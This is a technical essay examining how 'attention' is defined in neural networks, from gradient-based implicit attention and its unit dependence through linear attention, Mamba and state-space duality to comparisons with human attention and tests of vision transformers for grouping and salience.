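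The second example is ByteNet, a convolutional translation network that Kalchbrenner, Espeholt and colleagues, including Graves, presented in *Neural Machine Translation in Linear Time* (2016). ByteNet reads and writes single characters and has no attention mechanism, yet it scored 23.75 BLEU from English to German. Google's translator, which had one, scored 22.62 with characters and 24.61 with pieces of words. A heatmap of ByteNet's gradients (another name for these derivatives) links the English "to reach", which comes before its object, to the German "zu erreichen", which comes after it. Graves concludes that implicit attention allows the reordering. In 2016 he and his co-authors had described the heatmap only as showing sensitivity, and kept the word "attentional" for the mechanism of Bahdanau and colleagues.

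### Almost any formula passes

Suppose a system attends, in the implicit sense, whenever its output is more sensitive to some inputs than to others. The formula $y = 5$ fails this test because nothing affects its output. The sum $y = x_1 + x_2$ also fails because it is equally sensitive to both inputs. But $y = 3x_1 + 0.1x_2$ passes because its sensitivity is 3 to $x_1$ and 0.1 to $x_2$.

That last formula has the form of a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results. Statisticians choose the coefficients to fit a set of data. Graves's definition is permissive because a fitted regression fails the test only if its coefficients are exactly equal in size, which almost never happens with real data.

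Neural networks pass this test just as easily. Graves writes that they "naturally learn" implicit attention, but even before training, when its parameters are random, a network responds more strongly to some inputs than to others. Training changes which inputs get the stronger response. The translation example has a similar weakness. A network that reliably turns "to reach" into "zu erreichen", wherever the phrase appears, must depend on the English phrase in some way. Calling this dependence attention doesn't explain how the network gets the word order right.

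The method behind both examples starts from a linear formula. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on a network's score for a class, such as "dog". They first considered a score that is a weighted sum of the pixels, in which the size of each pixel's coefficient "defines the importance" of that pixel. Near any one photograph, a weighted sum also approximates a deep network's score, and its coefficients are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. So anyone who counts large derivatives as attention in the network should also count large coefficients as attention in the regression.

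### Changing the unit

Let $y = 3x_1 + 0.1x_2$ be the charge in pence for delivering a parcel, where $x_1$ is the distance in kilometres and $x_2$ is the weight in grams. If we measure attention by the Jacobian, the formula attends 30 times as much to distance as to weight. If the firm now records weight in kilograms, the formula becomes $y = 3x_1 + 100x_2$ and attends about 33 times as much to weight as to distance. The charges are unchanged. For example, sending a 2-kilogram parcel 20 kilometres costs 260 pence under both formulas.

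Whether even the plain sum fails the test depends on the units. With $x_2$ in grams, $y = x_1 + x_2$ weights both inputs equally and fails, but with $x_2$ in kilograms the same function becomes $y = x_1 + 1000x_2$ and passes.

Statisticians know this problem from regression, where the size of a coefficient depends on the input's units. Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, cites a regression that predicts the logarithm of men's earnings from their height. Its slope is 0.024 with height in inches, 0.00096 in millimetres and 1,549 in miles. He recommends dividing each numerical input by twice its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread, so that each coefficient compares a low value with a high one. In a regression that predicts the party allegiance of 989 Americans in 1992, the coefficient for being Black was twice the size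 of the coefficient for parents' party before rescaling (0.98 against 0.49). After rescaling, the coefficient for parents' party was larger (1.66 against 0.98). Gelman acknowledges that a rescaled coefficient also changes when the range of an input changes, even if the regression model stays the same. The ranking would therefore depend partly on which people the pollsters interviewed.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, make this point a formal condition for methods that divide a prediction among its inputs. An input's unit and zero point should not affect its share, so a temperature should get the same share in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. A raw derivative fails this condition. One remedy is to multiply the derivative by the difference between the input and a baseline value chosen for comparison. The unit cancels out, but the result depends on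 the baseline. With a baseline of zero weight and zero distance, weight adds 200 pence to the charge for the 2-kilogram parcel and distance adds 60. With a baseline of 1.9 kilograms and 10 kilometres, weight adds only 10 pence and distance 30. This is still an improvement, because people can state and defend a baseline, whereas the unit often depends only on how somebody happened to record the data.

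The problem is milder in Graves's examples. The pixels of a video frame share one brightness scale, so comparing them is reasonable. For the translation heatmap, Kalchbrenner and colleagues chose to add up the gradients of all the characters in each word, so a long word can look more important than a short one simply because its sum has more terms. Units would matter more in a network that takes both text and images, because no common scale relates a change in a pixel to a change in a word's vector.

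Saying that the parcel formula "attends to its inputs" is uninformative because the same is true of nearly every formula. It is more informative to say that the charge is more sensitive to an extra kilometre than to an extra gram, which could easily have been false and may be false for another firm. This statement names an output and two changes of a definite size. A statement about a network also has to name the input at which the sensitivity was measured. The observation about Enduro meets these requirements. The estimate of which action is best responds strongly to small changes in the pixels of a car immediately ahead, and barely responds to the picture when the road is clear.

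### What can be said for the broad definition

A defender of Graves can accept that it is uninformative to say only that a network has implicit attention. Every object has a temperature, but measuring the temperature of a particular object can still be useful. Measuring how sensitive a particular network is to its inputs can be useful in the same way. Sensitivity comes in degrees, so there is no need to decide where attention begins. Anyone with access to the network can compute its sensitivity, and the calculation is the same for networks of very different design.

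The attention weights in Bahdanau and colleagues' translator connect each output word only to positions in the source sentence. Kalchbrenner and colleagues point out that gradient heatmaps like theirs can also show how an output depends on the words already written or on any layer inside the network.

The readings have also passed some practical tests. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to find objects in photographs, although they had trained their network only on the names of the objects. They took the most sensitive 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours, used these to mark out the whole object, and drew a box around it. In a 2013 competition that allowed five guesses per photograph, the method failed on 46.4%. The winning method failed on 29.9%, but it had learned from examples that marked where the objects were.

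Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, tested the Jacobian on six language models with one to four billion parameters. For each token, they computed how far a tiny change to its vector could push the model's output in a chosen direction. They call this score "influence", but it is built from derivatives, so it measures sensitivity. They then replaced the vectors of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. For the smallest Llama model, on passages whose last word depends on clues scattered through the text, their summary score was −1.32, compared with −0.26 when they removed tokens at random. An older gradient method reached −1.28, so most of the improvement over random removal comes from using gradients, not from refining them.

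The choice of direction matters because different aspects of a language model's output can give different rankings of the tokens. Liu and colleagues offer one direction for the score of a particular next word, one for the whole set of probabilities and one for the model's confidence. They use the confidence direction to study how a Llama model continues a series of numbers. For series whose equations produce similar but never identical patterns, they write that the model "attends to" earlier stretches that resemble the most recent one. They base this on the Jacobian alone, without attention weights, so they are applying Graves's usage to a transformer.

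A derivative is still a limited guide to what would happen if an input were missing. If a formula's output equals its input up to 1 and then stays at 1, the derivative at an input of 5 is 0, yet removing the input lowers the output from 1 to 0. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) warns that gradient methods can underestimate a token's influence on a language model, or miss it entirely, for this kind of reason. Its remedy includes second derivatives, which measure how the slopes change. Although gradients are calculated the same way whatever the network's design, their reliability may also depend on that design. Liu and colleagues found that a method averaging gradients along a path from a baseline did better than theirs in one of their twelve comparisons, with a Gemma model translating German. They suspect this is because of the way Gemma alternates between nearby and distant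 context.

These results give us good reason to measure sensitivity but less reason to call it attention, since "sensitivity" is already a name for the quantity and the parcel formula is sensitive to its inputs too.

### Adding conditions one at a time

The mildest extra condition is that sensitivity must vary with the input. In a linear regression without interactions between inputs, as Gelman and Pardoe explain in *Average Predictive Comparisons for Models with Nonlinearity, Interactions, and Variance Components*, the expected effect of a one-unit difference in an input is just its coefficient. With curves or interactions, the effect depends on the values of the inputs. The parcel formula therefore fails this condition. The Enduro network meets it, but so does $y = x_1^2 + x_2$, which few people would want to call attentive. The formula's sensitivity to $x_1$ is $2x_1$, which is 0.2 when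 $x_1$ is 0.1 and 6 when $x_1$ is 3, while its sensitivity to $x_2$ is always 1. So it "attends" more to $x_2$ in the first case and more to $x_1$ in the second.

Requiring the system to compute weights as a separate step excludes the parabola, at least as people normally write it. A transformer meets this requirement because its heads compute attention weights. A plain feed-forward network, in which information passes through successive layers of fixed parameters, has no such step. The requirement concerns how a system works, so one system could meet it while another with identical outputs does not.

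Neuroscientists disagree about whether people meet this requirement. Lindsay describes evidence for a separate source of control. Weak electrical stimulation of the frontal eye field, an area that helps plan eye movements, produces effects like those of attention without moving the eyes. But *Refocusing neuroscience* questions whether attention is a cause or a consequence, and reports the view of Krauzlis and colleagues that it is a by-product of brain circuits that make decisions based on value. Hommel and colleagues also doubt that a single system does the selecting.

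Competition is a further condition, because weights that are computed separately need not compete. In a transformer, weights compete within a head but not across heads. A feed-forward network has no built-in competition between inputs, but training could produce it. For example, the formula $x_1 + \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ uses only operations common in such networks and equals the larger input. When the inputs differ, the output is sensitive only to the larger one. Lindsay reports that in people, attending to a visual feature raises the firing of neurons that represent it and suppresses neurons that represent very different features.

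Lindsay's own definition adds limited capacity. This has to mean a supply that the system can direct to one thing at the expense of another, because every machine has limited capacity in the sense of being finite. Some networks clearly have such a supply. Graves shows a 2014 network by Mnih and colleagues that classifies an image from six small glimpses, so a glimpse at one corner leaves fewer for the rest of the image. A standard transformer's attention is soft, so its weights do not limit how much computation each input gets. Someone could still argue that the weights are a limited supply because they sum to 1, or that a head has limited capacity because it must fit everything into one vector of fixed length.

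Lindsay cites experiments in which people stare at the centre of a screen while a cue indicates where a striped pattern will probably appear. They judge the pattern's tilt less accurately when it appears somewhere else. She takes this as evidence of a limited resource, though much the same result would follow from the theory that stimuli compete for the same neurons.

If attention requires control by a goal, most image classifiers don't attend, because they process a photograph in the same way whatever anyone wants to know about it. *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes adding a top-down goal to an existing network, which temporarily retunes it but leaves its original structure and its 1,000 possible answers in place. Transformers are a harder case. Graves notes that no controller issues the queries, since every vector is compared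 with every other, and he jokes that this may be "anarchist attention". An instruction in the prompt can change the attention weights, but the network processes it as more tokens, so it is open to dispute whether the instruction counts as the system's goal or just as part of its input.

Goals often direct people's attention, but not always. Lindsay describes experiments in which people who had to look at a particular target sometimes looked at a more conspicuous object instead. Defining attention as always controlled by a goal would exclude attention captured in this way.

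The last condition, from Wu's account, is that what the system selects must guide an agent's response. The Enduro network chooses among nine actions based on what is on the screen, and Wang and colleagues call it an agent. But if controlling something were enough, a regression could also qualify, because a linear formula can steer a machine. Wu avoids this by requiring the agent to be a subject with psychological states, and people disagree about whether any neural network has them. The condition is also contested for people, because *A dilemma for 'selection-for-action'* disputes that an action has to follow when something captures a person's attention.

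The table applies each condition separately. The regression is an ordinary one without curves or interactions, used for prediction.

| Condition | Linear regression | Plain feed-forward network | Transformer | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sensitive to some inputs than to others | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitivity varies with the input | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights computed as a separate step | No | No | Yes | **Disputed** |
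| Competition between items | No | Not built in, but training could produce it | Yes, within each head | Yes |
| Limited capacity that the system can redirect | No | No | **Disputed** | Yes, though the source of the limit is **disputed** |
| Control by a goal | No | Not unless someone adds it | **Disputed** | Yes for deliberate attention, no for captured attention |
| Guides an agent's response | No | No for a classifier, **disputed** for a game player | **Disputed** | Yes for deliberate attention, **disputed** for captured attention |

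### What a useful definition must exclude

Any useful definition has to exclude the parcel formula, and a change of unit must not affect what a system counts as attending to. What else the definition should exclude depends on its purpose. An engineer who wants to know whether a network contains an attention component needs only the condition about separately computed weights, which excludes linear regression and plain feed-forward networks and can be checked by reading the code. But this condition can't be used to determine whether the network does what a person does, since it is doubtful that people meet it.

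A definition for comparing networks with people must exclude the linear formula that steers a machine but include the person whose attention is caught by a flashing advertisement. Requiring every condition in the table would exclude both.

A transformer with random parameters also computes weights from its data, and those weights compete. If "attention" means picking out what is relevant, the definition has to exclude this network too. A condition on the mechanism alone can't do that, so the definition would also have to refer to a task and to what helps with it. Wang and colleagues had evidence that a network picked out what helped with its task in Enduro, where the advantage stream became sensitive to a car when the choice of action began to matter.

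## Which network designs count as using attention?

Reading a network's code may not show whether the network contains explicit attention, because many networks can run as either of two programs with identical outputs, only one of which computes a weight for each item. Several designs that researchers built to replace attention can run either way, and people disagree about whether those designs use attention.

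Loosely, explicit attention is a sum of items weighted by numbers computed from the data. Graves uses this description to separate attention from convolution, which also adds up weighted items but keeps the same weights for every input. The description also fits kernel smoothing, a statistical method older than neural attention. To estimate the price of a house, a statistician can average the prices of past sales, giving more weight to houses that resemble it. If the similarities to three past sales are $e^2$, $e$ and 1, dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the same weights softmax gives for scores of 2, 1 and 0. According to *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020), Tsai and colleagues described transformer attention as a kernel smoother in 2019. The 2020 paper's only condition on the similarity function is that it is never negative.

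Even a trained linear layer can count as using attention. Each step of gradient descent, the usual training method, adds to the layer's parameters the product of an error signal and the training input that caused it. The layer's response to a new input is therefore its untrained response plus a sum of the error signals from training, each weighted by the dot product of the new input and the training input that caused that error. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) treats these dot products as attention weights and uses them to study how training examples contribute to a prediction. On that reading, a linear regression fitted by gradient descent attends to its training data.

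### Unrolling a recurrence

A recurrent network reads one item at a time and keeps a running state. In a gated recurrent network, numbers computed from the data control how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new item to add. The simplest version has a single number as its state:

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the item at step $t$, $h_t$ is the state after that step, and the network computes $a_t$ and $b_t$ from the data. Starting from $h_0 = 0$ and substituting each line into the next gives

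$$h_1 = b_1x_1$$
$$h_2 = a_2b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$$
$$h_3 = a_3a_2b_1x_1 + a_3b_2x_2 + b_3x_3$$

Each step multiplies everything already in the state by the new $a$. An item $x_s$ therefore enters with the factor $b_s$ and picks up every later $a$:

$$h_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t}\left(b_s\prod_{k=s+1}^{t}a_k\right)x_s$$

The bracket is a number computed from the data, so the state is a weighted sum of all the items so far. Suppose the items are 10, 4 and −2, with $b_1 = 1$, then $a_2 = 0.9$ and $b_2 = 0.1$, then $a_3 = 0.5$ and $b_3 = 0.5$. Run as a recurrence, the state goes from 10 to 9.4 to 3.7. The weighted sum gives the same result:

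| Item | Value | Weight after step 3 | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 10 | 1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 4.5 |
| $x_2$ | 4 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.2 |
| $x_3$ | −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Total | | 1 | 3.7 |

These weights sum to 1 only because each $b$ after the first is 1 minus the corresponding $a$. If $b_3$ were 1, they would sum to 1.5.

More importantly, the recurrence can't change the relative weights of earlier items, as a transformer's attention head can. After step 2, the first item has nine times the weight of the second, and that ratio stays fixed because every later $a$ multiplies both weights equally. An attention head compares each new query with every old key, so an item that got almost no weight at one step can get the most at the next. The recurrence fits the loose description of attention, but it can't use a new query to look up an earlier item.

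### Linear attention and fast weights

Katharopoulos and colleagues started from the other side, with an attention head, and turned it into a recurrence. They replaced the exponential of the dot product with a similarity that splits into two factors, $\phi(q)^{\top}\phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed function that turns a query or key into a list of positive numbers. The query then comes out of the sum:

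$$\frac{\sum_{s\le t}\phi(q_t)^{\top}\phi(k_s)\,v_s^{\top}}{\sum_{s\le t}\phi(q_t)^{\top}\phi(k_s)}=\frac{\phi(q_t)^{\top}S_t}{\phi(q_t)^{\top}z_t}$$

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\phi(k_t)v_t^{\top},\qquad z_t=z_{t-1}+\phi(k_t)$$

The left side computes a weight for every earlier item. The right side avoids computing these weights by keeping a running table $S$ and a running total $z$, both updated once per token. This is called linear attention because the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, not the square of the length. Katharopoulos and colleagues report generating very long sequences up to 4,000 times faster than with a standard transformer.

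The result requires that each position draws only on itself and earlier ones, and that $\phi$ produces a finite list. Softmax fails the second requirement because splitting its exponential exactly takes an infinitely long list. So the claim in the title *Transformers are RNNs* (recurrent neural networks) is true of a standard transformer only if the state can be infinite or can grow with the text. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) states that a linear-attention head with vectors of length $d$ is a recurrent layer with a fixed state of $d^2+d$ numbers. For $d = 64$ that is 4,160 numbers, however long the text. A softmax head of the same size stores a key and a value for every token, which takes 128 numbers per token, so it stores more than 4,160 numbers by the 33rd token.

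Jürgen Schmidhuber described a close relative of linear attention in 1992, in *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories*. One network learns to change the parameters of a second network while both process a sequence. These quickly changing parameters, called "fast weights", store the items that attention weights would combine, and are not themselves attention weights. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that removing softmax from an attention head leaves a table of fast weights, to which each token adds the product of its value and its key. This equivalence leaves out normalisation, the division that makes weights sum to 1. The 1990s version also had no separate query, and it could pass the updated table through a further function that linear attention lacks.

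Schlag and colleagues used the equivalence to find a limit on linear attention. Suppose the table stores the value 10 under the key (1, 0) and −10 under the key (0, 1). The query (1, 0) returns exactly 10. If the network then stores 5 under the key (0.6, 0.8), the same query returns 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 13. The number of keys that can avoid this interference is at most the number of entries in each key. Softmax attention also blends values, but it stores every key and value separately, so it can still recover one value almost intact if that value gets nearly all the weight.

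*Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) shows how gated recurrent networks with a linear state can implement linear attention, and finds that such networks learned an attention-based method when trained on linear regression problems. This is stronger evidence than showing that a network's formula can be rewritten as attention, because the networks could have learned a different method. The construction for the LSTM, the most widely used recurrent network before transformers, needs a very specific configuration, so training may be less likely to find it.

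### Mamba and the state-space models

A state-space model is a recurrence like the one above, but with a vector as its state. The network writes each item into the state through a vector $B_t$, multiplies the old state by a matrix $A_t$, and reads out the result through a vector $C_t$. In Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, all three depend on the data. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unrolled Mamba's recurrence and found that item $s$ contributes to output $t$ with the weight

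$$C_t^{\top}\,(A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{s+1})\,B_s$$

This is again the product of the later $a$'s, but it now includes $C_t$ and $B_s$. $C_t$ comes from the current item and $B_s$ from the earlier one, so they act much like a query and a key, and the ranking of old items can change from step to step. Ali and colleagues conclude that Mamba's layers are "a form of attention models".

The table of weights is exact for the recurrent part of the layer, but it leaves out the short convolution and the gate around that part. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) later included most of what was left out. The weights don't pass through softmax, so they can be negative and need not sum to 1. Each channel also has its own table, so a small Mamba model for images has 384 tables per layer, while a comparable transformer has three,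 one per head.

Wolf and colleagues call Mamba and its relatives "attention-free" and rewrite them as "implicit causal self-attention" in the same abstract. "Implicit" here means that an analyst can derive the attention weights although the network never computes them. This is a narrower claim than Graves's point that every network is more sensitive to some inputs than to others. Later users have dropped the word "implicit". *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025), which applies a Mamba model to proteins, takes the 2024 result to show that Mamba "implements a variant of causal self-attention".

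Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, proved a closer match for a smaller class. If each $A_t$ multiplies the whole state by one number $a_t$, the weight becomes

$$(a_t a_{t-1}\cdots a_{s+1})\times(C_t^{\top}B_s)$$

This is linear attention, with $C$ as the queries, $B$ as the keys and $x$ as the values, except that each weight also shrinks according to the $a$'s in between. Dao and Gu call the match state-space duality. It doesn't cover softmax attention or the original Mamba, in which each entry of the state shrinks at its own rate. Dao and Gu acknowledge in a footnote that the connections relate only to "certain flavors of attention" and that their paper's title is a homage to that of Katharopoulos and colleagues.

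Rochau (2026), in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, extends the match between state space models and linear attention and identifies its limits. A model is a form of linear attention without normalisation if its matrices $A_t$ commute (the order of multiplication doesn't change the result), each matrix can be reduced to separate rates for separate entries, and one shared rule computes each token's coefficients from that token alone. The original Mamba, its two successors and many other designs belong to this class, but two well-known designs, DeltaNet and RWKV-7, generally do not.

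DeltaNet is hard to classify, even though it descends from linear attention. Its update rule, which Schlag and colleagues proposed to reduce interference, first removes part of whatever the table holds under a key and then writes the new value. Each stored value has a single numerical weight in the output, so DeltaNet fits the loose description. But the weight depends on all the keys written after that value, and it doesn't factor into a query-key match times some shrinkage. Rochau proves that many models outside the class can be rewritten without any shrinkage if each coefficient may depend on the entire text so far, so the description excludes very little when the coefficients can be computed this freely.

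### What an equivalence establishes

Dao and Gu warn that people often confuse attention as a function with attention as an algorithm. A function is a pairing of inputs with outputs, and an algorithm is a way to compute it. For example, two programs can sort a list by different steps and return the same result. Both count as sorting because "sorting" names the function, while "quicksort" names one of the algorithms. The proofs show that two formulas define the same function, but not whether "attention" should name the function or an algorithm.

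If "attention" means an algorithm that computes a weight for each item, the same trained model can attend at one time and not at another. Katharopoulos and colleagues point out that a linear transformer can process a whole text in parallel during training and run as a recurrence when it generates. Dao and Gu's Mamba-2 combines both methods in one calculation. By default, their program cuts the text into blocks of 64 tokens, computes weights between tokens in the same block, and carries information between blocks in a running state. By this definition, Mamba-2 attends from the 60th token to the 10th but not from the 70th to the 60th. A definition of attention should not depend on the block length, which an engineer can change without affecting the outputs beyond rounding.

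Naming the function avoids this, and some knowledge does carry over between designs. The duality let Dao and Gu use hardware methods developed for transformers, and their new program ran two to eight times faster than the one for the original Mamba. *Practical Computational Power of Linear Transformers and Their Recurrent and Self-Referential Extensions*, by Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, shows that many theorems about standard transformers also apply to linear ones. But an equivalence covers only the designs that meet its conditions. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) lists several formal connections between attention, state-space models and a kind of associative memory called a modern Hopfield network, but says they are "not the same architecture".

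It is more informative to list the properties of each design than to decide whether it deserves the name:

| Design | Weights depend on the data | Compares the current item with each earlier one | Weights sum to 1 | Keeps every item separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | No | No | No | No |
| Gated recurrence with a one-number state | Yes | No | Only with suitable gates | No |
| Linear attention without normalisation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
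| Linear attention of Katharopoulos and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mamba and Mamba-2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Softmax attention | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kernel smoothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A reasonable test for attention is whether a design compares the current item with each earlier one, since that comparison makes lookup possible. But kernel smoothing has every property in the table, so a definition meant to pick out neural networks would have to add that training shapes the queries, keys and values.

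### Who invented attention?

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said in 2024 that the 2017 transformer paper gets far more notice than the 2014 translation paper that introduced attention. Schmidhuber replied that attention had first appeared in his 1992 paper. Turing Post checked that paper for its article *Who came up with the term "attention"?* and found that the word does not occur there. Schlag and colleagues, however, cite a 1993 paper in which Schmidhuber discusses "internal spotlights of attention". Yoshua Bengio told Turing Post that his group knew before 2014 of computer vision work on attending to different parts of an image, such as a 2010 paper by Larochelle and Hinton. He added that cognitive scientists and neuroscientists had explored the idea even earlier.

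Bahdanau recalls first trying two "cursors" that moved through the source sentence and the translation. He then let the network learn where to put the source cursor, partly because he remembered how his eyes had moved back and forth during translation exercises at school. He called the system RNNSearch, and Bengio added the term "attention" in one of the paper's last revisions.

Who invented attention depends on how it is defined. If attention is a sum of stored values weighted by how well their keys match the current input, Schmidhuber has a strong claim. Bengio describes "a total budget of attention" that the network splits among locations, which requires weights with a fixed total. Bahdanau's 2014 design has such weights, but Schmidhuber's 1992 design does not. In *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier maps Schmidhuber's early fast-weight work onto the 2017 transformer, but the proof of equivalence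 covers only transformers without softmax. Bahdanau says the idea arose independently in Bengio's laboratory, and Turing Post found no evidence that the fast-weight papers had influenced it.

### Do good language models need attention?

Dao and Gu trained a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model that outperformed the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia transformer on standard language tests after both were trained on the same dataset. Whether this shows that a good model can do without attention depends on how one classifies linear attention and its relatives. *FON* (October 2026) classifies linear attention as "attention-free sequence modeling". *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (September 2026) classifies it as attention and puts state-space models in a separate class.

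Under the loose description, Mamba-2 uses attention, so its success isn't evidence that attention is unnecessary. The right test is a model whose weights don't depend on the data. Earlier state-space models have such fixed weights because they use the same $A$, $B$ and $C$ at every step, which makes them convolutions. Dao and Gu report that models with data-dependent weights do much better on language, so attention in the loose sense does seem to help.

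Linear attention is typically less accurate than softmax attention, according to *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025). Many recent designs, such as IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron-H, are hybrids that keep softmax attention in some layers and use linear attention or a state-space model in the rest. The usual reason, according to *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026), is that the softmax layers preserve the ability to retrieve details from a long context, while the other layers make the model more efficient to run. The need for softmax layers fits Schlag and colleagues' finding that a state of fixed size can't keep every item separate.

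General language tests may not reveal this weakness, because a model can predict ordinary text well and still be worse at finding one name in a long document. Rochau found that giving a state-space model more room to route values improved its recall in small experiments. The same change did not lower the error at predicting text in models of about 500 million parameters, though he trained each model only once.

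The linear layers in a hybrid reduce computing costs, but they also contribute to retrieval. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the softmax layers perform the lookup, while the linear layers help build the query and so help determine what the model looks up. The number of attention layers in a hybrid therefore depends on which kinds are counted. A model with 8 softmax layers and 24 linear-attention layers has 8 attention layers if only softmax counts and 32 if both kinds do. Only the 8 softmax layers store a separate key and value for every token.

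## Does transformer attention resemble human attention?

In their review *From Cognition to Computation*, Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024) compare the competition between weights in a softmax head with the way people follow one conversation at a noisy party. They then list differences in capacity, in the pathways that control attention, and in intention. Such differences apply best to a transformer that processes its input once, such as an image classifier. A language model runs again for every word it writes, and each word becomes part of its next input, so some of the differences shrink or disappear.

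### One pass or many

People can't process everything in front of them. Zhao and colleagues describe an experiment in which people counted basketball passes in a video, and half of them didn't notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. A transformer would do as much calculation on the patches showing the gorilla as on those showing the ball. It might still leave the gorilla out of its answer, but not because it lacked processing capacity. People also see sharply only at the centre of their view and have to keep moving their eyes, whereas most models encode a whole picture at one fixed resolution, as Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-Like Attention?*. This difference remains when a transformer writes word by word, because a standard transformer can draw on its whole context at every word.

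Parts of the input also compete less for attention in a transformer. A person can look at only one place at a time, but one attention head can put most of its weight on a face while another puts it on the background. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) compares a transformer's attention maps with those of a model trained on human gaze. The transformer's maps can highlight several separate regions at once, while the gaze model's maps tend to have a single smooth peak. The transformer's maps guided classification better, though they used more of the picture.

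In the brain, later stages send signals back to earlier ones. In a single pass through a transformer, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A language model partly makes up for this by taking its own output as input. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, points out that chatbots with a "thinking" step append their thoughts to the user's prompt and respond to the combined text. The top layer's output can then affect the bottom layer at the next step. But in a left-to-right model, earlier positions can't draw on later ones, so a new word doesn't change the vectors already computed for the question or the picture, only what later positions take from them.

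Zhao and colleagues call a transformer's allocation of attention entirely data-driven and say its attention weights are learned in training. But training fixes only the parameters. An instruction in the prompt can change the attention weights, whether or not that instruction counts as the network's goal.

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) write in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* that changes of focus do not appear in transformers "at all". That is fair for a network that classifies a photograph in one pass, but a transformer that writes a caption computes new weights over the photograph for every word.

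| Feature of human attention | Transformer, single pass | Language model writing a text |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity forces selection | No | No |
| Items compete for a single focus | Only within each head | Only within each head |
| Later stages affect earlier ones | No | Partly, because output returns as input |
| Goals direct attention | Only through the input | Only through the input, which can include the model's own plans |
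| The focus shifts over time | No | Yes |

### The case for calling it grouping

Mehrani and Tsotsos argue that "attention" is the wrong name for what vision transformers do. These networks cut a picture into patches and represent each patch as a vector, which Mehrani and Tsotsos treat as a provisional label for what is there. The dot product of a query and a key measures how compatible two labels are, and the weighted sum moves each patch's label towards the most compatible ones. Similar patches therefore become more alike and form groups.

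Transformer attention resembles relaxation labelling, in which a program revises each item's label based on its neighbours' labels, usually over several rounds. In 1978 Zucker described a form of it that groups items by similarity, much as people see red dots among blue ones as a group. Each layer of the original vision transformer performs one round, with the whole picture as the neighbourhood.

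To look for grouping, Mehrani and Tsotsos tested eleven trained networks from five families: ViT, DeiT, BEiT, Swin and CvT. Their 1,800 images each showed four rows of shapes. The rows alternated between two groups that differed in one feature, such as hue, size or orientation. The researchers recorded the output of each attention module, rescaled every channel (one entry of the output vector, mapped across the picture) to run from 0 to 1, and computed a grouping index:

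$$GI=\frac{|A_1-A_2|}{A_1+A_2}$$

$A_1$ and $A_2$ are the channel's average outputs over the two groups of shapes. Averages of 0.6 and 0.2 give an index of 0.5, and equal averages give 0. For the ViT network, the mean index was above 0.2 for every feature in every layer, and above 0.6 for hue in the first layer. The other networks also scored clearly above 0 in nearly all layers.

However, an index above 0 is weak evidence of grouping. Suppose a head gave each patch a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on every other patch. It would group nothing, but the index would still be positive because red and blue shapes would produce different outputs. A better test would be whether the index is higher after the attention module than before it.

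Mehrani and Tsotsos accept that grouping doesn't rule out attention, so they ran a second experiment on salience, the quality that makes an odd item stand out. They reasoned that a network without feedback could implement only this stimulus-driven form of attention. The experiment used 2,514 artificial images, each a seven-by-seven grid in which one item differed in colour, size or orientation, and 2,001 photographs in which one object differed from the rest.

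For the grids, they averaged each attention module's output over all channels to make a map. They took the map's highest point as the first "fixation", masked it, moved to the next highest, and counted the steps needed to reach the odd item. For ViT, chance performance was about 10% within 25 fixations and 40% within 100. Most of its layers did worse than chance, and the last layers of most of the other networks did no better than ViT's chance level. Odd colours were easier to find than odd sizes or orientations. Maps made after the module's output was added to the residual path did better, about as well as convolutional programs built to predict salience.

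In the photographs, the map should peak higher on the odd object than on the others, giving a ratio above 1. The best earlier salience program had reached 1.4. The transformers stayed below 1 in every layer except some later layers of two BEiT networks.

### What the odd-one-out test measured

Mehrani and Tsotsos chose to map outputs instead of attention weights because the outputs are what affect later layers. But the output at a position shows what that position gathered from the others. Whether the network selected an item depends on how much weight the other positions gave it. If every patch gave all its weight to the one red item in a blue grid, every patch would receive the red item's value vector. The outputs would then be identical everywhere and the map would be flat, so the network would fail the test even though it had selected the red item as completely as possible.

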